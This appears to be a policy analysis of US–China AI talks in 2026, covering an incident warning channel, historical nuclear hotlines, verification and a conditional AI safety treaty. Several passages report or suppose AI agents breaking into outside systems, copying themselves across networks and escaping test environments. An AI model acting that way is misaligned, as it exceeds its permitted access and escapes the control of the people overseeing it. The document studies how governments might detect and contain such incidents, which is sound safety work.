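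Both governments gave up very little by agreeing to this, since neither had announced any wish to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. The agreement revealed no secrets and did not involve the contest over chips. Sullivan thought it mattered because it showed that the two countries could agree on something about AI. He urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but says it showed little interest. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, they announced no dialogue on AI.

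### From Mythos to the September summit

In spring 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company withheld it from general release. A few weeks later, just before Trump's state visit to China in mid-May, American officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm about Mythos in Washington and Beijing had prompted quiet discussions about reviving the idea of an emergency channel. A senior official said the channel's form was still undecided.

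Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said that almost no US policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported that after the visit, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman confirmed on 19 May that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI.

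*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, presented the proposal to Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. The two governments would notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent wanted more openness between the two leading AI powers and presented the idea as a communication channel, not a treaty. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei had reported that the Americans would also raise AI cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and would ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

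The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks excluded export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Stanciuc calls these controls the subject China has most consistently wanted to reopen. China's official account of the meeting mentioned AI but not the American proposal.

China accepted within days. On 24 September, its Commerce Ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of that week's trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry said in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* that Bessent and He, who already led the trade negotiations, would also lead the AI dialogue.

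China also got things it wanted on trade at the same summit, including lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and an extension of the trade truce. These may have made it easier for China to accept AI talks without chips on the agenda, although neither government has described the trade terms and the AI talks as an exchange.

Putting AI under the trade talks helps because Bessent and He already meet often and their staffs know each other. But it also exposes the AI dialogue to quarrels over tariffs and minerals. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). If the truce collapses, the officials responsible for AI warnings will also be fighting over trade.

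### Two texts of one agreement

Xi's state visit to the United States lasted from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last day, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list of results, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), on 26 September. China's State Council, or cabinet, used the same words about AI as the ministry. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the State Council's text next to the American version.

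| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
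| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement |

The two governments' statements match in substance. Both describe a conversation about AI's risks and benefits and a channel they still have to set up. Neither defines what counts as an incident.

The most obvious difference is what each side calls the technology. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term "super intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept writing "artificial intelligence". This makes no practical difference as long as American officials use "super intelligence" to mean all AI. If they later used it only for the most capable systems, Beijing could classify an accident with an ordinary trading program as an AI incident while Washington didn't consider it a super intelligence incident.

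The Chinese text also says that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that defence officials from both countries held the first meeting of a working group on the subject in Washington on 2–3 November. The Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement. Nothing published so far connects this group to the AI channel, even though a malfunctioning military system would concern both.

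### What each side left out

The September agreement contains nothing that would have shifted the balance between the two countries. The United States kept its chip controls and tightened them again three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. Neither side accepted a limit on development. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. China had already rejected a slowdown. VOA reports that experts did not expect the two sides to discuss technological cooperation or comprehensive AI governance.

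The United States and China have promised only to talk and to warn each other, which requires very little of either side. In Geneva, they argued about chips and made no progress on anything else. In New York, the Americans refused from the start to discuss chips, and the two sides could agree on the little that remained.

Bessent has since described a slightly more ambitious programme. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that, in a speech in New York on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that he has also suggested discussing how to respond to AI agents nobody can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and criminals.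 These are American hopes for the talks, and China's September text does not mention them.

The two governments also disagree about whether other countries should help write the rules. China wants the United Nations to have a central role. It signed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July (Asia Times, 2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed dialogue with China but wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

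António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had urged the United States and China to talk, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026). But the channel they agreed on connects only the two countries, so other governments have little say in the arrangement. If it had existed in June 2026, it would have given Australia no warning of the Medicare breach.

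### Humans in military decisions

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He counted this among the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

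VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua as saying that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi had said much the same about AI in general at the White House in September, according to a summary in Financial Express' *US-China talks*. Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's account but do not confirm a promise about armed forces.

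Bessent also described the promise in more than one way in the same interview. He spoke first of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions", and later said that no major operation should start without human involvement. The difference matters for weapons such as the US Navy's Phalanx gun. Once the crew has switched it to automatic, it can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without a further order, because a person would be too slow. A rule covering any military decision might forbid that, but a rule covering only major operations would not.

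The word "involved" is just as vague, because it also covers an officer who approves whatever the computer recommends. Neither country could tell from outside how carefully the other's officers had decided.

The Shenzhen understanding covers much more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But both governments know the wording of the 2024 statement, while the only public account of the Shenzhen understanding comes from the US Treasury secretary, who does not run the armed forces. The understanding is best treated as a report of what the leaders said to each other. It could still become useful if the planned military memorandum put it in writing and explained which decisions it covers.

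Trump said after the meeting that both leaders wanted regulations on AI, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Yet VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". He may have meant that each country should write its own rules, which would require no further agreement with China.

### Is the incident channel working?

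The meeting in Shenzhen was separate from the round of AI talks that Bessent and He were supposed to lead in November. UDN, a Taiwanese news site, reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both governments had confirmed that round for 27 November. But the report was published before the talks were due, so it is not evidence that the delegations met. Until one of the governments gives an account of the talks, they should be treated as scheduled but not confirmed to have taken place.

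On 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. A week later, public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The publicly known plans for the channel were therefore incomplete in mid-November, but this doesn't rule out a private telephone number or progress since then.

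Suppose an American company is testing AI agents, and they break into a Chinese hospital's computers and copy files for two days before the company notices. Four questions would have to be settled before the channel could handle this incident well.

- **Which incidents trigger a warning?** The American proposal covered national security events. Copied hospital files may not be one, and an attack that closed the hospital might be. Both governments would want to avoid reporting every minor intrusion, but each would probably set the bar higher for its own mistakes than for its rival's.
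- **Who staffs the line?** Paul Triolo told VOA that it would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson said that an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems should quickly reach the leaders themselves. Trade negotiators could do neither job well at three in the morning.
- **What must the sender disclose?** A message detailed enough to help the hospital may also reveal something about the model. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.
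- **What follows an alert?** China might have to acknowledge the message, or it might be free to treat it as a confession. The United States might offer help with the repair, or nothing. Without an agreed next step, an American official could reasonably fear that a warning would start the crisis it was meant to prevent.

Ben Berkowitz noted the first gap the morning after the summit, writing in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what kinds of notification each side would give. The two governments would not have to make the answers public. But if their officials privately hold different ideas of what counts as serious, one side may stay silent in good faith and the other will think it has been deceived.

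It is also unclear who is supposed to call. If the channel is for warnings about one's own models, the United States would have to call about the hospital, and could do so only after the company had found the fault. A victim may notice an attack earlier. If China could use the channel to ask whether anyone recognised the agents, American laboratories could start checking their logs days sooner. China would also find it easier to ask than the United States would to confess, so a question may be the more likely first use.

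### Did alarm bring the two sides together?

American officials say that alarm over Mythos revived the talks. The order of events supports that claim better than it supports the assumption, easy to make after the summer of 2026, that the attack on Hugging Face then moved them forward.

| Date in 2026 | AI event | Diplomatic step |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Anthropic announces Mythos | US officials explore an emergency channel |
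| 19 May | | China confirms that there will be a formal dialogue |
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports an intrusion | |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its agents were responsible | Reuters reports that the dialogue is planned |
| 20 September | | The United States proposes incident alerts |
| 23–25 September | | The leaders agree on the dialogue and the channel |
| 19 November | | The leaders discuss military AI in Shenzhen |

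China confirmed the dialogue almost two months before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have started it. Nor can the attack have produced the idea of an emergency channel, since American officials were discussing one in May and Xi had shown interest in one in 2023. OpenAI's breach of the Australian website is an even weaker explanation for either, because the Australian government learned of it only in September.

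The summer incidents may still have influenced what the negotiators discussed. By September, the public had seen what AI agents could do, and the Americans wanted to discuss them. But American officials had already raised runaway AI in Geneva in 2024, so they did not need an attack to put it on the agenda. The incidents could have changed how seriously the Chinese side took the issue, which is the part outsiders know least about.

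The case that Mythos prompted talks is stronger. Trump and Xi met in October 2025 without starting any talks on AI. When they met again in May 2026, they did start them, and the people involved named Mythos as the reason. A change of president can't explain the difference, since both men were in office for both meetings.

The two governments had spent months calming their trade dispute, and they need results to announce at each summit. Trump had accepted the invitation to Beijing before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of Mythos. Nearly every step on AI since 2023 has come at or just before a meeting of the two presidents, including steps that no particular incident preceded. The summit calendar therefore explains most of the dates, though alarm about Mythos may have put AI on the list of results.

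The timing also cannot show what alarmed the officials. Mythos was dangerous to both countries, but it also proved that the United States was ahead. Remler told the Los Angeles Times that many Chinese technologists were impressed by the model "to the point of despair". A Chinese official might have wanted talks because AI had become a common danger, or because talking is one of the few ways to influence a rival that is pulling ahead. Either motive could lead to the same talks, but the second would disappear if China caught up.

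Chinese state media and commentators said the reverse, that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing the race, particularly after China announced its 28 partnerships, Asia Times reports. The dates are also a problem for this explanation. The two countries agreed in May to hold a dialogue, and the partnerships came in July, so they could at most have made Washington more eager.

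Alarm didn't change what the two sides were willing to give up, even if it did lead them to negotiate. After Mythos, the Hugging Face attack and the Australian breach, the United States still excluded chips, China still refused to slow down, and the leaders agreed to something Xi had seemed to want three years earlier.

### As much as the relationship can bear, or a first step?

Chris McGuire, who worked on the US National Security Council, said the September summit's limited results might already be close to the most the US-China relationship can accommodate. VOA reports that he also thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence.

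The pessimists have the better historical evidence. The 2024 nuclear statement was supposed to be a first step, but nothing followed it for 18 months. Military communication between the two countries has also been fragile. China suspended a line to the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two sides agreed to restore communication, but UA.News describes contacts since then as limited. An AI channel could likewise remain formally in place but stop working during the kind of crisis it was created to handle.

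Optimists can point out that the steps have become more practical, since a channel needs people on both sides to run it, while the sentence about nuclear weapons required no action. The AI talks also continued despite a new round of chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal for the next round of talks was simply to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough, but thought that even a modest agreement could support later cooperation.

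A channel builds confidence only if the two sides use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A thinks there is a 60% chance that B wants to cooperate. A cooperative B would report 80% of its serious incidents promptly, and an uncooperative B would report 30%. After one prompt warning, A should raise its estimate to 80%. In the earlier trust dilemma, A held back only if it thought the chance that B would do the same was at least two thirds, so one warning could be enough to change A's policy.

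If A instead discovers an incident that B kept quiet, A's estimate should fall from 60% to 30%. Setting up the channel therefore also creates a new way to lose trust, because staying silent about an incident counts more against B when B had an easy way to report it. If no serious incident occurs, or B's engineers never notice one, A's estimate does not change, no matter how many times the delegations meet.

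Warnings about small incidents would let each side test whether the other tells the truth. A warning about a minor break-in carries little risk for the sender, and the recipient can check it against its own records. The American proposal would exclude such cases because it covers only incidents serious enough to count as national security events. The first real warning might then concern an attack on a hospital or a power grid, and the officials receiving it would have had no earlier chance to find out whether the other side is truthful.

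Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If the two governments have named the offices at each end of the line by then, or exchanged a test message, McGuire's estimate of how much cooperation the relationship can support will look too low. If they only promise again to keep talking, that would be consistent with the estimate.

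## What would make rivals warn each other and act together?

Governments that distrust each other have set up emergency lines before. Some of those lines worked in a crisis, and on others nobody answered.

### From the hotline to the risk reduction centres

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev had to communicate through ordinary diplomatic channels, and some messages took many hours to arrive. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes how Kennedy's advisers received contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what the Soviets wanted. The two governments had discussed a direct line before the crisis but had not agreed on one. They signed an agreement in June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August.

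The Moscow-Washington hotline carried typed text because its designers feared that telephone calls would lead to hasty decisions, outbursts and mistranslations, according to Simon and Simon's *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (2017). The two sides tested the line every day, according to Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, or every hour, according to eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool*. The Americans often sent baseball scores and the Soviets sent passages from Russian literature. With such regular tests, the operators would soon have noticed a fault.

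American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in a crisis in June 1967, when Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan. The two governments supported opposite sides, and their leaders exchanged 19 messages in six days. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, off the Egyptian coast. American aircraft took off toward it, and Soviet or Egyptian officers could have concluded that the United States was entering the war. President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, what the aircraft were doing. Kosygin passed this on to Egypt and told Johnson that he had.

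Two days later, Kosygin used the same line to threaten action, "including military", if Israel did not stop fighting. Johnson replied calmly but ordered American warships closer to Syria. Miller concludes that the hotline made the crisis worse at that moment. Neither side had used it in the three weeks before the war, when there was still time to prevent the fighting.

Simon and Simon find that the hotline worked well for passing on information but poorly for negotiating. On 6 June, Kosygin sent a position that the Soviet leadership had apparently settled about ten hours earlier. Johnson's reply took another five hours. By then their ambassadors were meeting at the United Nations, and the American ambassador gave his Soviet counterpart the contents of the reply in person.

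A hotline is of little use if officials don't know when to use it. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union set out when they had to warn each other in the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*. According to a summary by PNND, a network of parliamentarians who favour disarmament, each side had to notify the other immediately of any accident or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and of unidentified objects on early-warning systems if they created a risk of nuclear war. A government could therefore report something it had detected without first working out who had caused it.

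The 1971 agreement also required each country to give advance notice of missile launches that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. In 1988 the two governments agreed to give notice of long-range missile launches from land and submarines, because their earlier agreements covered only some of these launches, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*.

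At sea, the danger came from captains who harassed each other's ships. In May 1967, an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships and required captains to signal risky manoeuvres. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints, even after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. As a result, the two leaders never had to deal with most collisions and near misses.

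In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, staffed day and night. The centres send the notices that arms control treaties require, and can also send messages that no treaty covers. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) report in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* that staff test the line every two hours by contacting a person at the other end. They argue that the centres have proved their worth, but admit that it is hard to measure how much danger the centres have prevented.

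### The Hainan collision and the balloon

On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 110 km from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island without permission. American officials spent hours trying to reach Chinese counterparts who did not take their calls. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and released them after the United States wrote that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing.

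A hotline had linked the two presidents since 1998. The two countries had also agreed that year to hold regular talks on safety at sea, but they had no agreed rules for encounters between aircraft.

After a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, an American fighter jet shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February 2023. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart soon afterwards, and China refused. Its defence ministry later said the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

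American officials wanted the phone line to work however bad relations were, but Beijing saw agreeing to talk as part of the relationship and refusing as a way to protest. In 2001, China also considered the surveillance flight itself the offence, so treating the collision as an accident would have conceded part of its case.

Chinese officials may also have been unable to answer. American diplomats often say that nobody in Beijing will speak for the government in a crisis until the top leaders have agreed on a position. The Soviet system was just as centralised, but in June 1967 its leaders were in session throughout the war and could approve messages quickly.

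According to American officials, Beijing is also wary of crisis lines because it sees them as seat belts for a reckless driver, who will go faster if a crash seems less dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a surveillance flight near China is worth 6 points to the United States and has a 10% chance of causing a collision. Without a working line, a collision might escalate, and the United States would lose an average of 100 points. The average loss per flight is then 10 points, more than the flight is worth, so the United States stops the flights. If a line reduces the loss from a collision to 40 points, the average loss per flight falls to 4 and the flights continue. Each collision would be less dangerous for China, but China would face more of the flights it wants to end.

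This reasoning fits the Hainan incident better than the 2023 balloon incident, in which the intruding aircraft was China's own. It also applies less well to AI accidents, because agents could escape from Chinese laboratories too, and China would then be the country asking for patience. Beijing could still object that a good warning system makes it safer for American companies to race. Requiring developers to stop any test that leads to a warning would partly answer that objection.

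These cases are too few to show which cause matters most. But the Soviet–American arrangements that lasted had rules about when to call, and people on both sides used them even when there was no crisis. An agreement to open a hotline is not enough. Miller notes that India and China reportedly agreed on one in 2010, but it had still not opened ten years later because of a dispute over details.

### An AI warning, step by step

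Suppose an American laboratory is testing AI agents, and some of them break into a Chinese port's computers and begin to copy themselves. An engineer notices at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. A warning sent through the present US–China channel would have to pass through six steps, and it could fail at any of them.

First, **the company reports the incident to its own government**. It will probably want to wait until it understands what happened. To prevent that delay, the law could require a short first report within, say, four hours, and let the company correct mistakes later without a penalty. Sometimes the company will not notice the incident. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) therefore proposes that citizens, as well as companies, be able to report harm from AI.

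**A national body then checks the report.** On a Saturday morning, it may have no engineers on duty, or the duty officer may need approval from three ministries before contacting China. One remedy, based on the example of the risk reduction centres, is to keep technical staff on duty at all hours. They would also need written authority to send a provisional warning if nobody has disproved the report within, say, six hours.

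**The body next decides whether the incident meets the agreed threshold.** Because each government may judge its own accidents leniently, the threshold should depend on what engineers can observe, such as an agent running on machines its developer does not control. The two governments could also classify the same 20 past incidents separately and compare their answers. If they agreed on only 14, they could argue about the other six before a real emergency. Experts who spoke to VOA thought even an exchange about recent incidents would show that both sides were serious about the channel.

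The threshold also depends on how much sending a warning harms the sender. Suppose a warning gains the sender 100 points if the danger is real, through help with the clean-up and the trust it preserves. If each warning also loses the sender 2 points through staff time and mild embarrassment, the sender should warn whenever the chance of real danger is above 2%. If angry headlines raise the loss to 30 points, that chance has to be above 30%. Keeping warnings confidential would avoid the headlines, so governments would send them earlier.

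Security officials may remove so much from the technical message that the port's engineers can't use what is left. An agreed form would help, with spaces for the systems at risk, the traces the agent leaves, what blocks it and how it reacts when blocked. The first message would not need to describe the model. It should be written in both languages and sent over a line separate from the public internet. An agent that controls part of a network might forge a warning, so officials from the two sides would also need to exchange secret codes in person beforehand.

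Chinese engineers may suspect that an American warning is a trick and wait. They will find it easier to act if they can test every claim on their own machines without running any American software.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that they think nine warnings in ten are correct. They find traces of the agent 90% of the time when a warning is correct, and something that looks like a trace 5% of the time when it is wrong. The chance that the warning is correct then rises to more than 99% if they find traces and falls to about 49% if they find none. Even at 49%, the port should go on searching and block the suspect connections, but closing it entirely would be hard to justify.

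**Both countries take measures.** The United States may shut the agents down on the laboratory's servers and assume the problem is over while copies still run in China. Or one side's emergency measures may look hostile to the other. With a list of measures drawn up in advance, each side would know what to expect. No-regret measures could come first, followed by steps that both sides announce before taking them. Each government should also tell the other when it thinks the danger is over. Engineers could review every warning once a year, much as the two navies reviewed their collisions.

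### False warnings and questions about secrets

Miller points out that a dishonest government can use a hotline to deceive. A false AI warning might persuade a rival to close a port or take a radar network offline. A true warning can also be a way to spy. If the United States warned China of a real flaw in one type of power-station controller and then watched which Chinese stations shut down for repairs, it would learn where China used that controller.

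The recipient can protect itself by first trying measures that take little effort and by spreading its repairs over several days. It could also say only whether it has received the message and contained the agent. But the sender may need to know which machines still hold copies, which this answer would leave out.

A recipient can use the channel to gather intelligence too. If China asked 50 follow-up questions about the agent, it might learn from the answers how the American model works. The two governments could agree in advance on the few questions a sender must answer quickly and leave the rest for a later meeting. If the warning concerns an unrepaired flaw, the sender can make the flaw harder to exploit by telling the software's manufacturer at the same time and by explaining how to block the agent before explaining the flaw.

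Both sides have a reason to be truthful as long as they expect to need the warning channel again. Suppose a false warning would gain a government 20 points now but lose it 5 points a year afterward, because its rival would ignore its warnings. Over ten years the government would lose 50 points, so the lie isn't worth telling. A government that plans to attack next week wouldn't be deterred by those later losses. Officials should therefore be most suspicious of an unusual request to disconnect an important system when war already seems close.

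### Which safety research can rivals share?

A warning channel helps only after something has gone wrong. Rivals could also work together to prevent accidents, but some safety research would make the other side stronger. Bucknall and colleagues look at four areas of technical work and ask whether cooperation in each would advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than one's own side, expose secrets, or give someone an opportunity to do harm.

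| Area | Why rivals might share it | What could leak or go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI | They confirm a specific claim and need not reveal much else | Chip designs and data-centre security; a hidden flaw that lets a cheater pass |
| Common procedures and standards | They mostly write down what both sides already know | Little, unless they cover national security in detail; one side may write them to suit its own companies |
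| Shared tools and computers | Researchers can build on each other's work | Details of national infrastructure; secret changes to the tools; use of the computers for weapons |
| Tests of models | Each side can understand the other's results | Methods for getting the most out of a model; knowledge of cyber or biological weapons |

Bucknall and colleagues find the first two areas best suited to cooperation between rivals. For example, a method that measures how much computing power a company used to train a model does not make the model better. There are precedents for checking one thing without revealing others. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let others fly unarmed aircraft over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

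Someone who helps design a verification system could leave a way to cheat it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in public and paying outsiders to find faults. This is sensible for software but harder for chips, because companies won't want to publish their designs.

Joint tests of models are riskier because a good test has to show the most a model can do, and techniques that help testers do this can also help developers improve their models. For example, asking a model to "think step by step" once improved its results on many tasks. A joint test of cyberattacks would also reveal what each country knows about them. Rivals could more safely compare how often their models produce false or biased answers.

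Bucknall and colleagues do not rule out cooperation in the riskier areas. They find that joint tests of monitoring systems, which check a model for dangerous behaviour, carry less risk than joint tests of the models themselves. Such tests would be useful after the incidents of 2026, when several companies did not notice for weeks what their agents had done. Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure the benefits of each area, so the safest work may not be the most valuable. A common definition of an AI incident looks like a good place to start, because it reveals almost nothing and the warning channel can't work well without one.

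Some of this cooperation could build on existing research ties. By 2017, China had become American researchers' most frequent foreign partner on AI safety papers, and it remained so through 2022, the last complete year in the data. However, most American safety research had no foreign co-author.

### Restraint that begins when others join

Research and warnings do not stop either country from building a dangerous system. A government that would accept limits may still refuse to go first. It can instead make a conditional commitment to limits that take effect only when others join, when a particular danger sign appears, or when both have happened.

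In the earlier trust dilemma, a country scored 4 if both held back, 2 if both raced and 0 if it held back alone. A can offer to hold back only once B does. If B refuses, both race, and A scores 2 instead of the 0 it would get by holding back alone. The offer is therefore safe for A, provided A can tell whether B is really holding back.

Suppose B joins but may cheat. If inspectors catch B, both countries go back to racing and A gets 2. If they miss the cheating, A gets 0. Without inspections, joining is better for A than racing only if the chance that B cheats is below 50%. If inspectors catch three cheaters in four, joining is better as long as that chance is below 80%. Imperfect inspections can therefore make an agreement possible between countries that trust each other very little.

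Countries can also make commitments that take effect only when a danger sign appears. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit organisation, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *Time* in November 2024. Its members, which would have to include the United States and China, would agree to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to a loss of control. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* argues that neither country would then have to slow down alone, and that they wouldn't need to agree on whether the danger is two years away or ten.

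Scholefield and colleagues set out the treaty in more detail in 2025. It would apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, ideally including military ones. Public AI safety institutes would examine these models during development, with access to their inner workings. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the governments would have to make sure development paused. Auditors would check each developer's security and safety procedures, and cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power they used.

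The treaty lets the institutes set the limit on computing power. Other proposals range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so the highest limit is 10,000 times the lowest. Any limit would also need frequent revision. If better methods halved each year the computing power a model needs, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, and a limit of 2 × 10²⁵ would no longer cover it.

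### Could anyone check a conditional treaty?

Scholefield and colleagues rank four groups of methods for checking that countries comply. The table starts with the one they consider most feasible.

| Method | What it can show | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|
| Customs and financial records | Where AI chips go and who pays for them | Largely; smugglers can avoid it |
| Satellites, infrared images and electricity use | Where the large data centres are | Largely; small or hidden sites are harder to find |
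| Inspections | What equipment a site has and how its operators use it | In principle; the country has to let inspectors in |
| Devices built into chips | Where chips are and whether someone has joined many together | No; it needs more research and perhaps changes to existing chips |

Even good inspection rules may go unused. The treaty that bans chemical weapons lets a member demand a sudden inspection of a site in another country, but no member did so in the first 25 years after the treaty took effect in 1997. One reason is that a mistaken accusation embarrasses the country that made it. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body could inspect AI sites, so that rivals would not have to send their own officials.

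All four methods are better at finding computers than at judging how dangerous a model is. The treaty relies on the safety institutes to judge the danger, but their tests are still unreliable. Small changes in how testers word a question can change the result. Britain's institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

The article in Time would let developers continue if they could show that the risk of losing control was below, for example, 0.002% a year, or one in 50,000. Testers relying only on operating records would need about 150,000 years without a failure to be 95% confident of meeting that standard. Developers would instead have to argue from how the model works, and researchers don't yet understand large models well enough to do this.

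Rivals would also have to accept each other's safety judgements. An institute can probably get full access only to models from its own country, so Washington would have to trust a Chinese institute's finding that a Chinese model was safe. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no single official institute, and five organisations shared the work.

The treaty requires very little until the danger sign appears, which should make it easier to sign. It then requires a great deal just when complying is hardest, because a country whose model is close to the limit may also be close to a decisive advantage. Its leaders could press their own institute to find the model safe. The signatories could reduce this temptation by choosing the danger signs early, before either knows who will reach them first. For example, they could agree that a model must be paused if it copies itself out of a test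 network, whatever its developer says about the cause.

According to the Time article, all existing AI was far below the level at which people could lose control of it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 makes that harder to accept, though two institutes could still disagree about whether it should have triggered a pause.

Smaller conditional commitments need much less checking than a treaty on AI development. For example, the United States and China could agree to cut the same list of connections for 24 hours if engineers on both sides confirm that an agent is copying itself between their networks. Each could see within minutes whether the other had complied, because a disconnected network stops responding. Neither would have to open a laboratory to inspectors or give up any progress in AI. Rivals could try this kind of agreement long before they were ready for such a treaty.

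### Which pressures would remain?

| Measure | Pressure it mainly relieves | Pressures it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A staffed and tested line | Doubt about who attacked | Cost of disclosure; fear of a rival's future strength |
| A common definition and a limited first message | Cost of disclosure | Doubt about an attack that no developer recognises; fear of a rival's future strength |
| A promise not to punish prompt reports | Cost of disclosure | Distrust of the promise itself; fear of a rival's future strength |
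| Joint research on verification | Distrust | Doubt about who attacked; fear of a rival's future strength |
| Conditional limits with inspections | Distrust and part of the fear of a rival's future strength | Doubt about who attacked; cost of disclosure |

A hotline can reduce doubt about who is behind an attack only if the answer is credible. Both an innocent government and a guilty one would deny responsibility. An innocent one can do more, such as asking its laboratories to search their records for traces of the attacker and sharing what they find. It can also offer to cut connections at the same time as the victim. A guilty government could do some of this too, but it would then have to help stop its own attack.

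Some measures relieve one pressure and add to another. Inspections reduce distrust, but they make disclosure riskier because inspectors may see more than they came to check. A promise of confidentiality makes a government more willing to send warnings, but it also keeps the public and other countries from learning about the danger. The two governments could limit that harm by agreeing that, once the most exposed systems are safe, they will publish how to block an agent.

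Fear of a rival's future strength is the hardest pressure to relieve. Warnings and common definitions do not reduce it, and conditional limits would require better inspections and tests than exist today. A government could report every accident truthfully and still be a year away from a system that would let it dominate its rival. Its warnings would make accidents less dangerous, but the rival would have as much reason as before to consider sabotage.
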